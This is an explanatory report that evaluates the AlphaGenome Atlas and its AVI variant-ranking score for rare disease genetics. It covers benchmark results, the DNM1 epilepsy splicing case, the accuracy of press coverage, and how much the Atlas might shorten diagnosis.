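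ClinVar, the public database of classified variants, contains enough examples to compare different types of variant. Google DeepMind tested how well AVI separates pathogenic variants from benign ones, again using AUPRC, on which a perfect ranking scores 1:

| Type of SNV | AVI | Best competing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 (GPN-Star-V) |
| Intronic | 0.76 | 0.44 (GPN-Star-V) |
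| Synonymous | 0.57 | 0.35 (CADD) |
| 3′ UTR | 0.50 | 0.18 (GPN-Star-M) |
| 5′ UTR | 0.26 | 0.27 (GPN-Star-V) |

A synonymous variant changes a codon to another codon for the same amino acid. The untranslated regions (UTRs) are the parts of the finished RNA before (5′) and after (3′) the protein-coding sequence.

The competing tools rely heavily on evidence from evolution. GPN-Star compares the genomes of many species to learn which DNA letters tend to occur at each position. Its V version uses vertebrate genomes, and its M version uses mammal genomes. CADD combines dozens of kinds of evidence, including conservation across species, and was trained to distinguish changes that have survived during human evolution from simulated random mutations. Like AVI, neither tool was trained on clinical diagnoses.

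Only scores in the same row can be compared, because the share of pathogenic variants, which determines the AUPRC of a random ranking, differs between variant types. AVI's 0.26 for 5′ UTR variants could be a decent result if very few of them were pathogenic. But AVI did no better on these variants than a model based on evolution alone.

AVI outperforms other methods by a wide margin on intronic and synonymous variants. When these variants are harmful, the cause is often a change in splicing. A synonymous variant leaves the amino acid unchanged, so if it causes disease, it usually does so by disrupting the RNA. AVI's margin is small for protein-altering variants because the other methods already performed well on them.

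The 5′ UTR result also makes sense, because none of AVI's inputs measures how much protein the cell makes from a given amount of RNA. Some harmful 5′ UTR variants create a false start signal or otherwise change how efficiently the cell translates the RNA into protein, and a variant that affects only translation is likely to get too low a score.

The intronic result is less relevant to DNM1 than it looks. Laboratories mostly review the parts of introns close to exons, so ClinVar's pathogenic intronic variants are probably concentrated there. AVI's 0.76 may therefore mainly reflect how well it recognises damage to normal splice sites, and much less how well it finds false splice sites deeper in an intron. The DNM1 variant is 41 letters from its exon, which is not very deep but is beyond the range that many laboratories check.

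The runner-up for introns, GPN-Star-V, is also a general-purpose model. The splicing programs SpliceAI and Pangolin would be harder to beat, as the near tie in the DNM1 screen showed. Neither was the runner-up, which suggests that this comparison did not include them. The result of 0.76 against 0.44 shows that AVI is a much better general-purpose score for introns, but it isn't evidence that AVI finds splicing variants that specialised programs would miss.

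### The problem of circularity

Switzerland Omics argues that ClinVar is not fully independent evidence, because the specialists who classify variants use some of the same information as the programs being tested. A laboratory may call a variant pathogenic partly because its position is highly conserved. A program that gives conserved positions high scores will then appear to be right about that variant, even if the variant doesn't cause disease.

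AVI learned from population frequency, so it cannot simply have memorised ClinVar's labels or learned that variants in certain much-studied genes are usually pathogenic. Switzerland Omics considers training on population frequency a good choice. But AVI still uses conservation as an input, so the overlap with the specialists' reasoning remains.

Under the clinical rules, a variant that is too common to cause a rare disease counts as benign, so many of ClinVar's benign variants are common. AVI learned to separate common variants from rare ones, so the ClinVar test also resembles its training task, even though AVI has to infer a variant's frequency from the biology instead of looking it up.

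A laboratory discards common variants before it ranks a patient's candidates, so it has to use the score to distinguish one harmful rare variant from thousands of harmless rare ones. AVI's training treats all of these rare variants, including the harmless ones, as "proxy impactful". A fairer test would compare pathogenic variants only with equally rare benign variants, and AVI's AUPRC would probably be lower.

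### Genome-editing screens

Laboratory measurements avoid the circularity because no specialist has to decide which variants are harmful. In saturation genome editing, researchers make every single-letter change in part of a gene, in the DNA of living cells. They usually choose a gene the cells need to survive. After a week or two, they sequence the cells again. If a variant has become scarce, the cells carrying it have died or grown slowly, so the variant must have damaged the gene.

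Google DeepMind tested AVI and other tools against ten such screens that it had held out from training. It measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. AVI had the highest correlation in eight of the ten, according to Switzerland Omics. This supports the idea that AVI measures real damage, and does not just reproduce the habits of the people who classify variants, more strongly than the ClinVar results do.

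The screens cover only some kinds of variant. They typically include exons and the edges of introns, because most changes that affect a cell's survival occur there. They provide little evidence about distant regulatory DNA or about genes that only neurons need. AVI's first place in eight screens also doesn't show how large its lead was.

### Outside tests of AlphaGenome

Ten of AVI's inputs come from AlphaGenome, so tests of that model are also relevant. Its developers report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that it matched or beat the strongest competing models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variant effects. Independent researchers Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* that models of this type perform strongly on stretches of the genome left out of training, but less consistently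 across genetic variants and cell types.

The way the models learn helps explain that difference. AlphaGenome can predict gene activity in an unfamiliar stretch of DNA from many features at once, such as the typical makeup of a promoter, where the copying of a gene begins. Predicting the effect of an SNV requires isolating what a single letter contributes when everything else stays the same, and AlphaGenome's training contained few direct examples of that.

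Models that predict gene activity from DNA sequence have long been weak on distant regulatory DNA. This includes enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of letters away. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (Karollus et al., 2023) reported that the models of the time mostly ignored distant enhancers. AlphaGenome reads a longer sequence than most of those models, but *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) still lists the need for rigorous tests against experiments on distant regulatory DNA among AlphaGenome's main limitations.

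The most detailed outside test of AlphaGenome's scale came in July 2026. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) examines 20,549 SNVs in 15 promoters and enhancers. Its experimental measurements came from work that Martin Kircher and colleagues published in 2019. They placed copies of each promoter or enhancer beside a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure, and recorded how each letter change altered that activity.

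The July study compared how widely the predicted and measured effects vary at each location. The ratio of predicted to measured variation would be 1 everywhere if AlphaGenome's scale were correct, but it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79. Predictions typically varied 2.3 times as much as measurements for promoters within 500 letters of the start of a gene, but only a tenth as much for enhancers at least 10,000 letters away. The same predicted change can therefore be ordinary at a promoter but extreme at a distant enhancer.

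That makes it hard to compare variants from different parts of the genome. When the study ranked all the SNVs together by raw score, a variant with a measurable effect ranked above a variant without one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Part of this mismatch may be an artefact of the experiments. A reporter assay moves the enhancer next to the gene it controls. In the genome, the SORT1 enhancer is 123,000 letters from its gene, and a change there may well have a smaller effect than in the assay. AlphaGenome predicted the effect on the real gene. According to the study, reporter activity can differ from activity in the genome, and only five enhancers in its sample are more than 10,000 letters from their genes.

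The rankings within each location are a better guide because they don't depend on the scale. In the study's figures, the median Spearman correlation is 0.41 for the eight promoters and 0.13 for the seven locations further away. So AlphaGenome's predictions of gene activity are moderately good at identifying the important letters in a promoter, but only slightly better than chance in an enhancer.

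Even at promoters, the ranking is approximate. A well-known mutation in the promoter of the gene TERT drives many cancers. It had the largest measured effect of 777 SNVs in brain tumour cells, but AlphaGenome ranked it 14th. That is in the top 2%, which is still useful for choosing which variants to test, but a researcher who could test only the top five would miss it.

### Which of these findings apply to AVI

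The July study tested only one AlphaGenome output, the predicted change in the amount of RNA. AVI combines that prediction with 17 other inputs, and its ranking of the same 20,549 variants could be much better or no better. The Atlas contains the scores for all of these variants, so the two rankings would be easy to compare.

AVI may be less affected. In the study's separate analysis of variants around 12 genes, the spread of AlphaGenome's RNA predictions fell about 25-fold between a promoter and a point 100,000 letters away, while the spread of its DNA accessibility predictions fell only about twofold. AVI uses both, and could have learned in training to rely more on accessibility where the RNA prediction is small.

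AVI has no input for the distance to the nearest gene, so it cannot correct for distance directly. Converting the raw score to a rank does not help, because the variants stay in the same order. If AVI scores enhancer variants too low relative to promoter variants, the enhancer variants will also be too low in the whole-genome ranking that a rare disease team uses.

These results provide little evidence about splicing, because the study did not examine AlphaGenome's splicing scores. There is no obvious reason for those scores to weaken with distance from the start of a gene, since splicing depends mostly on the letters around the splice sites, wherever in the gene they are. The DNM1 screen is more relevant evidence about splicing, and AlphaGenome did well on it.

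No independent group appears to have published a test of AVI's ranking in the three months after its release. *BEND 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from November, includes AlphaGenome but not AVI. One of its tasks is to choose mutations that change a gene's activity on one genetic background but leave it largely unchanged on another. That is useful for designing DNA, but very different from finding the cause of an illness.

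*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (October 2026), which describes an AI system for interpreting SNVs, uses AVI for only one variant, a common one associated with colorectal cancer. The paper gives the variant's AVI as 0.570 and describes this as high predicted impact. AVI's raw and ranked scales are easy to confuse. On the ranked scale, 0.57 would be very low, because about 88% of all possible SNVs would score at least as high. If 0.57 is the raw score, it has to be converted to a rank before it can be interpreted.

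Switzerland Omics proposes a more convincing test. Researchers would choose variants of uncertain significance before knowing their effects, and the variants would cover several mechanisms, not only splicing. They would record AlphaGenome's predictions, introduce the variants into suitable cells, and check whether each one had an effect, as well as the effect's direction and size. The DNM1 screen did something like this for one stretch of one gene.

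### Is a splicing variant a favourable example?

Žiga Avsec, one of AlphaGenome's developers, told Kahn that the model works well for variants that affect splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. Avsec also said that the Atlas is less accurate overall than AlphaFold was for protein structures, and that researchers should not treat its predictions as "the universal truth".

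Splicing is easier to predict than the activity of enhancers because its signals are short and vary little between cells, and because RNA sequencing gave AlphaGenome precise examples to learn from. Enhancers have no signals like these. An enhancer may work only in one kind of cell at one stage of development, and it may control a gene other than the nearest one. Other enhancers can also compensate when it fails. If no laboratory has measured the relevant kind of cell, AlphaGenome had no data on it to learn from.

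The evidence is also good for variants near the start of a gene. Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter looked for rare variants that alter the levels of proteins in the blood, using data from up to 54,189 people. Switzerland Omics describes a region upstream of the gene PLA2G7 that contained 526 rare variants. When these were tested together, their link to the protein's level did not pass the study's threshold. Only four were in AVI's top 1%, and people who carried one of those four had protein levels 1.73 standard deviations lower on average. Filtering with JARVIS, an older score, left 33 variants and gave a weaker statistical signal. The result does not show which of the four affect the protein's level, but AVI had clearly removed many irrelevant variants.

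Kahn reports that, according to the Atlas manuscript, AlphaGenome has a limited ability to capture indirect effects, which occur through changes in the levels of regulatory proteins. If a variant halves the amount of a protein that switches on a hundred other genes, AlphaGenome may correctly predict the change in the gene that encodes the protein. But it cannot predict the resulting changes in the other genes, most of which are on different chromosomes.

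The DNM1 variant is a favourable example, and not only because it affects splicing. Its false splice site is near a normal exon, the illness is severe, dominant and begins early in life, and the gene was already on the lists that laboratories use. The variant may still be representative of what AVI will find. Splicing errors account for many of the non-coding causes that laboratories can identify today, though partly because they are the easiest to recognise and test. An illness caused by one changed letter in a distant enhancer would be much harder to explain, and neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn describes such a case that AVI has helped to solve.

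## How did the press describe the case, and how accurate were the accounts?

Four of six prominent press accounts reported the DNM1 case, and they got most of the facts right. The technology site The Next Web made the worst mistake when it conflated the case with a separate study of British volunteers. Some headlines were also bolder than their articles, especially one in China that credited Google with using AI to "crack" rare disease.

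The six accounts are Kahn's in Fortune; Liu's in Yicai; Constantin's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease research* (2026) in The Next Web; Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*; SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026); and Nature's news story *DeepMind's new genome 'atlas' charts effects of all 9 billion human gene mutations* (2026). The Nature story also circulated in Chinese. Wen's article in China Science Daily has the same headline, and Liu Xia names Nature as the source in *最全面人类基因突变分子效应图谱发布* (2026).

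| Account | Claim about rare or genetic disease | Evidence for it | People quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn (Fortune) | May speed up the understanding of genetic diseases and the search for cures | DNM1 case in detail; ranking test on solved cases | Kohli, Avsec, Hawkes, Zeitlinger, Birney |
| Constantin (The Next Web) | Could speed up rare disease research | DNM1 case in brief | No one |
| Scientific American | Could transform the understanding of genetic diseases | An outside expert's opinion; no DNM1 case | Kohli, Avsec, Sebat |
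| SiliconANGLE | Should aid the understanding of genetic diseases and speed up research into cures | No DNM1 case | Avsec, Hawkes, Zeitlinger |
| Liu (Yicai) | Google used AI to crack rare disease (headline) | DNM1 case in brief | Covill, Hawkes |
| Nature, in Wen's version | Can help diagnose rare, unexplained diseases | DNM1 case in one sentence | Hariharan, Avsec, Hawkes, Dias, Frazer, Lehner, Kircher |

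### The DNM1 case

Kahn's account is by far the fullest. It includes three details missing from both of Google DeepMind's posts about the Atlas: the inconclusive blood test, the 13 extra amino acids and the new classification. The blood test helps explain why earlier researchers missed the splicing error, and anyone can check the number of amino acids against the position of the false splice site. Kahn also reported the test on solved cases, so Fortune's readers could see that AVI usually ranked the cause outside the top 50.

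Kahn exaggerates slightly in describing the affected version of the gene as "found only in the brain". It is the dominant version there, but Harms and colleagues also detected a little of it in skin cells.

Constantin covers the case in three short sentences, which are accurate but incomplete. They mention the false splice site, the laboratory screens and the link between DNM1 and epileptic encephalopathy, but they don't mention a patient, so a reader wouldn't learn that the variant might explain someone's illness.

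Liu's article is more careful than its headline. The Chinese verb in the headline, 破解, can mean to crack a code or to solve a mystery, and both meanings are too strong for one variant in one patient. In the article, Covill calls the method a powerful way to identify new candidate variants, meaning variants that might explain an illness. Liu describes the DNM1 finding as a key splicing error but leaves out the epilepsy and the laboratory tests. The news portal Phoenix republished the article under the same headline 34 minutes after it appeared on Yicai's site.

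Liu also writes that it is almost impossible to test in the laboratory whether each of the 9 billion changes affects health, "but AI can". AlphaGenome predicts the molecular effects of a change but does not test whether it affects health, and a person can have a large molecular change without becoming ill.

In the Chinese versions of Nature's story, Wen and Liu Xia both call the variant a possible cause of one severe epilepsy case, though the Chinese word could also mean "probable". This wording is closer to the official classification, "likely pathogenic", than that of Google DeepMind's shorter post, which says the prediction helped to "successfully solve the case".

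Kahn, Constantin, Liu and Wen all omit the two similar variants that researchers had already explained in the same intron, which makes the case look more like the discovery of a new disease mechanism than it was. They also don't mention that AlphaGenome nearly tied with SpliceAI and Pangolin in the DNM1 screen. Kahn mentions only one older method, CADD, which does not specialise in splicing.

### The UK Biobank study

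Most of the accounts also described the University of Exeter study in which Gareth Hawkes looked for rare non-coding variants that change protein levels in the blood. The data came from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health information about British volunteers. According to Switzerland Omics, the study covered 2,028 proteins in up to 54,189 people and included only variants with a frequency below 0.1%.

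Rare variants are hard to study one at a time because each has so few carriers. Geneticists therefore group the variants in a region and compare people who carry any of them with people who carry none. But in non-coding DNA, most variants in a group do nothing, and they can hide the effect of the few that matter.

An invented example shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose a region contains 500 rare variants, and five of 54,000 participants carry each one. Four of the variants lower the level of a protein by 1.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people normally differ), and the other 496 have no effect. The results depend heavily on which variants go into the comparison:

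| | All 500 variants | Only the four that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 2,500 | 20 |
| Average difference from other people | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| Typical difference by chance | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The real effect is smaller than the chance variation in the first comparison but more than seven times as large in the second, although the group there is tiny.

Researchers do not know in advance which four variants matter, so Hawkes used the Atlas to guess. The analysis kept only variants in the top 1%, by AVI or by AlphaGenome's predictions, and then applied standard statistical tests. The burden test works best when all the variants in a group change the protein level in the same direction. SKAT allows for effects in opposite directions, and the ACAT tests can detect a signal even if only a few of the variants have an effect.

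The gain was large in the region near PLA2G7, where AVI cut the 526 rare variants to four. With all 526, the strongest result came from a test in the ACAT family. If the region had no link to the protein, a result that strong would occur by chance about once in 90 million tests. That missed the threshold, which was very strict because the researchers ran so many tests. With only the four variants, a simple burden test gave a result that would occur by chance about once in 6 trillion tests. That figure and the size of the effect suggest that only about 18 participants carried any of the four.

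Across all the proteins, filtering with the Atlas increased the number of independent associations by 22%. After the researchers accounted for individual variants already known to affect protein levels, 241 associations remained, and 177 of these came from groups that the Atlas had helped to select.

Google DeepMind writes that this let Hawkes "pinpoint specific regulatory variants driving the abundance of critical proteins". Switzerland Omics is rightly more cautious. A stronger association shows that a larger share of the filtered group matters, but it doesn't show that any one variant works as AlphaGenome predicted. AVI's other inputs, such as conservation, may also explain part of the stronger association.

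Hawkes then looked for links between the top 1% of non-coding variants and body mass index, and identified 19 regions of the genome. Google DeepMind presents these as a guide for further research. It doesn't say in either of its posts how many of the 19 an ordinary search would have missed, so this result is harder to judge than the 22% increase.

Kahn and SiliconANGLE both describe the protein study correctly. Constantin reports "22% more non-coding associations" without saying what the variants were associated with, then immediately discusses body mass index. A reader could easily think the 22% refers to body weight.

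### Rare variants and rare diseases

The Next Web's main error comes a few lines later. After describing the two studies separately, Constantin sums them up as work on British data that "produced a result an American institute then checked in the lab". The Broad Institute did not test Hawkes's associations, and the DNM1 variant did not come from UK Biobank. Covill and O'Donnell-Luria found it in a patient whose case they were studying with the GREGoR Consortium, and the laboratory screens tested that finding. Constantin's version would make the evidence for both studies look stronger, because it implies that a lab had confirmed the Exeter associations and that one group had independently checked another's discovery.

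The word "rare" makes the two studies easy to confuse. In the Exeter study it refers to how many people carry a variant, while in GREGoR's work it refers to how many people have a disease. Each person has two copies of most of the genome, so about 1 person in 500 carries a variant with a frequency of 0.1%, but a disease that affected 1 person in 500 would be four times too common to count as rare.

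Everyone carries rare variants, including healthy people. Wright and colleagues found that 0.26% of the variants in a typical genome have a frequency below 0.01%, or roughly 11,000 to 14,000 per person. Some of these may slightly alter a common trait such as body mass index, and most of them probably have no measurable effect.

In the PLA2G7 example, the four variants had an unusually large effect on the level of a protein in the blood, but the study did not show that they made anyone ill. If the protein's level follows a bell curve, carriers had a lower level, on average, than about 96% of people. The remaining 4% amount to more than 2,000 participants, nearly all of whom must have had low levels for other reasons.

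A statistical search like Hawkes's could not have solved the DNM1 case, because it needs a group of carriers to compare with other people, and the DNM1 variant is absent even from gnomAD. With so few known carriers, researchers have to rely on laboratory tests, family members and patients with similar variants.

NIHR Exeter BRC's press release about Hawkes's work, *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), says that the higher a variant's AVI score, the more likely the variant is to cause disease. This is defensible as a statement about averages, since pathogenic variants in ClinVar do tend to score higher than benign ones. But AVI ranks variants by predicted impact, not by likelihood of causing disease. A variant can reach the top 1% because it changes the level of a blood protein, even if there is no evidence that it harms anyone.

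### Errors about the paper and the model

SiliconANGLE reported that Nature had published the Atlas paper. According to Kahn, however, the paper was going on bioRxiv, where biologists post manuscripts before peer review, and Wen also calls it a preprint. The error may have arisen because Nature did publish two related items, the paper on the AlphaGenome model in January 2026 and a news story about the Atlas. Readers of SiliconANGLE's report may reasonably have assumed that the DNM1 result had already been peer reviewed.

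SiliconANGLE also made smaller errors, most of which flatter the model or change the meaning of a caveat:

- It dates the launch of AlphaGenome to January 2026. Google DeepMind first announced the model in June 2025, as Liu correctly reports.
- It describes AlphaGenome as having "outperformed" other models in 25 of 26 tests. The abstract of *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* has "matches or exceeds", which allows for ties.
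- It blames gaps in the training data for AlphaGenome's trouble with indirect effects. Kahn lists these as two separate limitations.
- It describes the Atlas as a tool "that should only be used to form part of a clinical diagnosis". This sounds like approval for limited clinical use, but Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any.

SiliconANGLE may have introduced some of these errors by condensing Fortune's article, which was published more than nine hours earlier. Several passages in the two articles closely match. Both, for example, describe the Atlas as a catalogue of what each change does to "the machinery that switches genes on and off", a phrase that appears in neither of Google DeepMind's posts. The two accounts therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

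Scientific American got the scope of the Atlas wrong. It says that AlphaMissense makes predictions for coding DNA and that the Atlas "covers everything else". The Atlas covers both coding and non-coding DNA, and AVI ranks variants in both on one scale.

The magazine also reports Avsec's view that the Atlas may be especially useful for questions involving more than one variant. This view and Avsec's warning, in Wen's article, about the combined effects of several variants can both be true. Hawkes's study, for example, used scores for hundreds of millions of variants, but the Atlas had calculated each score separately.

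Scientific American calls the Atlas "far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database of protein structures. Avsec had told reporters, more mildly, that the predictions were not as accurate overall. The gap cannot be expressed as a single number, because AlphaFold's database contains predicted protein shapes and the Atlas contains predicted changes in laboratory measurements.

### Where the wording came from

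Many phrases that recur in the coverage come from Google DeepMind. Constantin uses "incorrect splice site", "experimental screens" and "strongly linked to epileptic encephalopathy", all of which appear in the company's announcement. Kahn and Scientific American both quote Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice president for science, as saying at the press briefing that it was the first time any researcher could access a comprehensive map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser".

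Kohli's remark is true only in a narrow sense. Researchers could not previously browse AlphaGenome's detailed predictions for different tissues across the whole genome, but websites such as GeneBe already let them look up a variant in a browser and see scores from several prediction programs. Kahn gives a similar impression by writing that researchers had until then run "such a model" one variant at a time, which is roughly right for AlphaGenome but not for older programs with precomputed scores, such as CADD.

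The most popular image was the needle in a haystack. Google DeepMind used it for the GREGoR cases, and Avsec used it in an interview with Scientific American. Hawkes spoke of shrinking the haystack in a statement that Google DeepMind gave reporters, and both Kahn and SiliconANGLE printed it. Liu used the Chinese equivalent, a needle in the sea. The image describes the search well but what follows poorly, because a harmful variant near the top of a ranking, unlike a needle in hay, may look much like the harmless ones around it.

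Some reporters went further than their source in describing how much the Atlas would speed up research. SiliconANGLE writes that, according to a Google DeepMind blog post, the Atlas should "dramatically" speed up genetic research. The announcement and the shorter post both use "accelerate", but neither contains "dramatically" or any measurement of time saved. Constantin and Kahn are more careful, using "could" and "potentially". Kahn and SiliconANGLE also mention possible cures. Google DeepMind refers more cautiously to finding new targets for treatment, and the DNM1 work concerned a diagnosis, not a therapy.

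### What outside experts said

Several of the people who praised the Atlas in the press had helped create or test it. Google DeepMind lists Covill, Hawkes and Julia Zeitlinger, who studies gene regulation at the Stowers Institute for Medical Research, among the contributors. Their comments are useful accounts of what they did with the Atlas, but not independent assessments.

Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, who is not on that list, told Scientific American that the Atlas could help speed up the search for disease-causing variants because "we don't actually have to compute anything". A laboratory can look up the predictions instead of running the model itself.

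Mafalda Dias and Jonathan Frazer, computational biologists at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Spain, said in Wen's article that most rare disease researchers could not practically run a model like AlphaGenome across a whole genome, so they usually rely on models that need less computing power. Dias and Frazer expect the Atlas to be valuable because it removes that obstacle.

Kahn quotes a statement from Ewan Birney, who directs the European Bioinformatics Institute. Birney said the institute is working to add AVI scores to its Variant Effect Predictor, a widely used program for annotating variants. Laboratories that already use the program could then see the scores without downloading a separate file. Birney argued that such tools reach their full value when they are open and connected to other data. His statement endorses scores that his own institute plans to distribute, and it concerns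 access more than accuracy.

Ben Lehner, a molecular biologist at the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, made the most critical comments. He expects the Atlas to be very useful but not revolutionary, and told Nature that this was not an "AlphaFold moment". He thinks the predictions of models like AlphaGenome are still far from excellent, and that doctors should not base clinical decisions on them alone. He wants researchers to focus on producing more experimental data, which could eventually make genome models as good as AlphaFold.

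Martin Kircher, the bioinformatician at the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin who led the 2019 experiments on promoters and enhancers, called the Atlas a practical and generous way to let more people use a powerful model. He also said it cannot replace experiments or considering each patient's circumstances when making a diagnosis. None of the outside experts in these accounts commented on the DNM1 variant.

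## Could the Atlas speed up rare disease research?

The Atlas saves computing time and can shorten the list of variants that a team has to review, but no one has shown that it leads to earlier diagnoses. Google DeepMind and Kahn do not say how long the DNM1 investigation took, or how long it would have taken without the Atlas. The claim in Constantin's headline that the Atlas could speed up rare disease research is therefore still a prediction.

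### How long each step takes

In a survey by EURORDIS, a European alliance of rare disease patient groups, people waited almost five years on average from their first symptoms to a diagnosis. Families can spend much of that time going from doctor to doctor or living with a wrong diagnosis before anyone sequences a genome, and a better variant score cannot shorten that part of the wait.

Once a laboratory has the patient's sample, the time depends mostly on whether the cause is easy to recognise. The durations in this table are rough, and they differ a lot between laboratories:

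| Step | Typical time | Can a precomputed ranking shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | A day or two on the machine, plus any wait for a place in the queue | No |
| Filtering | Minutes to hours | No |
| Ranking | Minutes with stored scores, or about a day to run AlphaGenome on one patient's rare variants | Yes |
| Interpreting a candidate | Minutes to days, or years if important knowledge is missing | Sometimes |
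| Laboratory testing | Weeks to months | Only by helping to choose the right test |
| Finding further patients | Days to years | Hardly |
| Clinical classification | Hours, once the evidence is available | Hardly |

Laboratory testing is slow because cells take time to grow. Testing a single variant in a minigene usually takes several weeks. Testing the patient's own skin cells takes about as long because the lab must first grow enough of them. Turning those cells into neurons takes months.

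Finding a second patient can take even longer. A given SNV should arise as a new mutation in roughly one child in 180 million. About 130 million children are born worldwide each year, so on average fewer than one newborn a year would have it, and most children never have their genomes sequenced. Even for letters that mutate about ten times as often as others, a team could wait years for a match. Doctors use linked databases to find colleagues with similar patients. They can search for a known variant by its position and letter change, without a prediction of its effect.

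Interpreting a known variant can take years. Parthasarathy and colleagues explained c.1197-8G>A, the DNM1 variant eight letters before exon 10a, four years after it was first reported. AlphaGenome's predictions for brain tissue might have led researchers to exon 10a sooner, but they would still have needed the minigene test and the brain RNA to be confident.

### Less computing

At about a second per variant, AlphaGenome would need 18 to 22 hours to score one patient's 65,000 to 80,000 rare variants. Software can look up the same variants in the AVI file in minutes, so the Atlas saves less than a day of computer time per patient. A team that scored only the variants in its gene panel would save an hour or two at most.

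The Atlas saves much more computing time when researchers analyze an archive. The GREGoR consortium has data from more than 7,500 people. If all of them had complete genomes, one copy of AlphaGenome would need 15 to 19 years to score their rare variants, and a hundred copies would need about two months. Both times would be shorter in practice because relatives share many variants. With the stored scores, the consortium can rank everyone's variants with very little computation, and rerank them whenever it changes its filters.

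Stored scores also save the time spent setting up the model. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist experienced with such tools, told Scientific American that researchers would no longer have to compute anything. He expects this to streamline his laboratory's work "quite a bit", but gave no figure for the hours saved.

Covill's team used precomputed scores in the DNM1 case, but this probably saved little time. Google DeepMind had offered AlphaGenome through a programming interface since June 2025, and the team could have used it to score the patient's rare variants in about a day. It was more important that AVI turned thousands of predictions per variant into one ranking.

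### Fewer candidates

The earlier in the list a ranking lets specialists stop, the more time it saves them. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier calculations with Karolinska's 1,567 genes, plus an invented review time of 20 minutes per variant.

| Lowest AVI score reviewed | Variants to review | Review time | Includes the DNM1 variant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 to 63 | 17 to 21 hours | Yes |
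| 25 | 16 to 20 | 5 to 7 hours | Yes |
| 30 | 5 or 6 | About 2 hours | No |

With a limit of 30, the team could finish the work in a morning but would miss the DNM1 variant. No one has established the best limit. Choosing one is harder with AlphaGenome's raw scores. According to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, the model's developers state that it has no calibrated threshold for effect size, so users choose their own. AVI puts all variants on a common scale, but a laboratory still has to decide how many disease-causing variants it is willing to miss to get a shorter list.

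Ranking variants helps less when the parents' DNA has already narrowed the search to a few new ones, as it had for the boy Harms and colleagues described. The Atlas should therefore save more time in services like Karolinska's, which seldom use a family-based approach.

The DNM1 case is an example of this kind of search, but the number of variants the team reviewed before finding the right one is not documented. The best evidence that AVI shortens the search comes from GREGoR's solved cases, where it ranked the causal variant in the top 50 more than twice as often as CADD did. A specialist working down the AVI list would therefore reach the answer early more often, but the comparison did not measure the time saved.

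AVI can also increase the time a laboratory spends on each patient. A laboratory that used to ignore introns may now have a dozen intronic candidates to check. Suppose a team tests the three best non-coding candidates in each of 100 undiagnosed patients, and the true cause is among them in eight patients. The team would diagnose eight more patients, but 292 of its 300 tests would not lead to a diagnosis. Some of those 292 would still show a real change in splicing, because a variant can disturb a gene without making anyone ill. The team would then need further evidence, such as the parents' DNA, to rule these variants out.

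### Earlier diagnoses

Ranking variants faster barely shortens an investigation that is already under way. In a hypothetical 30-week case, sequencing takes 4 weeks, reviewing variants takes 1, laboratory tests take 10, and finding other patients and agreeing on a classification takes 15. If a better ranking halved the review time, the family would get its answer in 29.5 weeks.

The DNM1 case was different because the investigation had stalled. Earlier researchers had looked at the patient's DNA and blood RNA without finding the cause, and repeating the same tests would not have helped. The Atlas could shorten the wait by years for such a patient if they would otherwise remain undiagnosed until somebody happened to look at the part of the intron containing the variant, but we can't know how long that would have taken in this case.

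So the Atlas is most likely to bring diagnoses forward through reanalysis, in which a laboratory goes back to stored data from patients it could not diagnose. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that reanalysis works even without the Atlas:

| Study | Patients | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Solve-RD (Europe, 2025) | 6,004 families, mostly with exome data | 8.4% from systematic reanalysis, 12.6% including separate expert reviews |
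| Talos (Australia, 2025) | More than 4,700 undiagnosed people | About 5% |
| Elbracht and colleagues (Germany, 2026) | 69 people with an earlier exome analysis, who then had genome sequencing | 26% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the German patients had new sequencing as well as a new analysis, and there were only 69 of them. Talos, a program that automatically checks old data against new knowledge, flagged little more than one variant per family on average, so specialists could run it repeatedly across thousands of people. AVI on its own gives a much longer list, so it makes sense to use it inside such a program.

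The Solve-RD results also show what undiagnosed patients had been waiting for. Systematic reanalysis found 552 disease-causing variants, and 464 of them were SNVs or short insertions and deletions. Of those 464:

- 67 were in genes that researchers had only recently linked to a disease.
- 187 had a new classification in ClinVar.
- 210 moved to a new class after the project's own experts reviewed them.

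In most of these cases, the obstacle was missing knowledge or an overly cautious earlier judgement. AVI has no information about which genes cause which diseases, so it would not have supplied the knowledge missing in the first group. It might have flagged some variants in the other two groups, but the experts would still have had to decide what those variants meant.

Solve-RD could learn little about deep introns because nearly 95% of its data came from exomes. An archive of complete genomes gives AVI more data to work with. If AVI helped diagnose just 1% of the more than 3,000 families in GREGoR, about 30 families would get an answer. The scores are already stored, so trying this would take little computation. So far, Google DeepMind and Kahn have described one such diagnosis.

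### Why the effect could be large

The strongest argument for the Atlas is that it may lead people to examine variants they now ignore. AVI ranks variants in the non-coding 98% of the genome on the same scale as the rest, so a specialist can work through a single list. This would be more valuable than speeding up the current search, which never reaches a variant 41 letters inside an intron.

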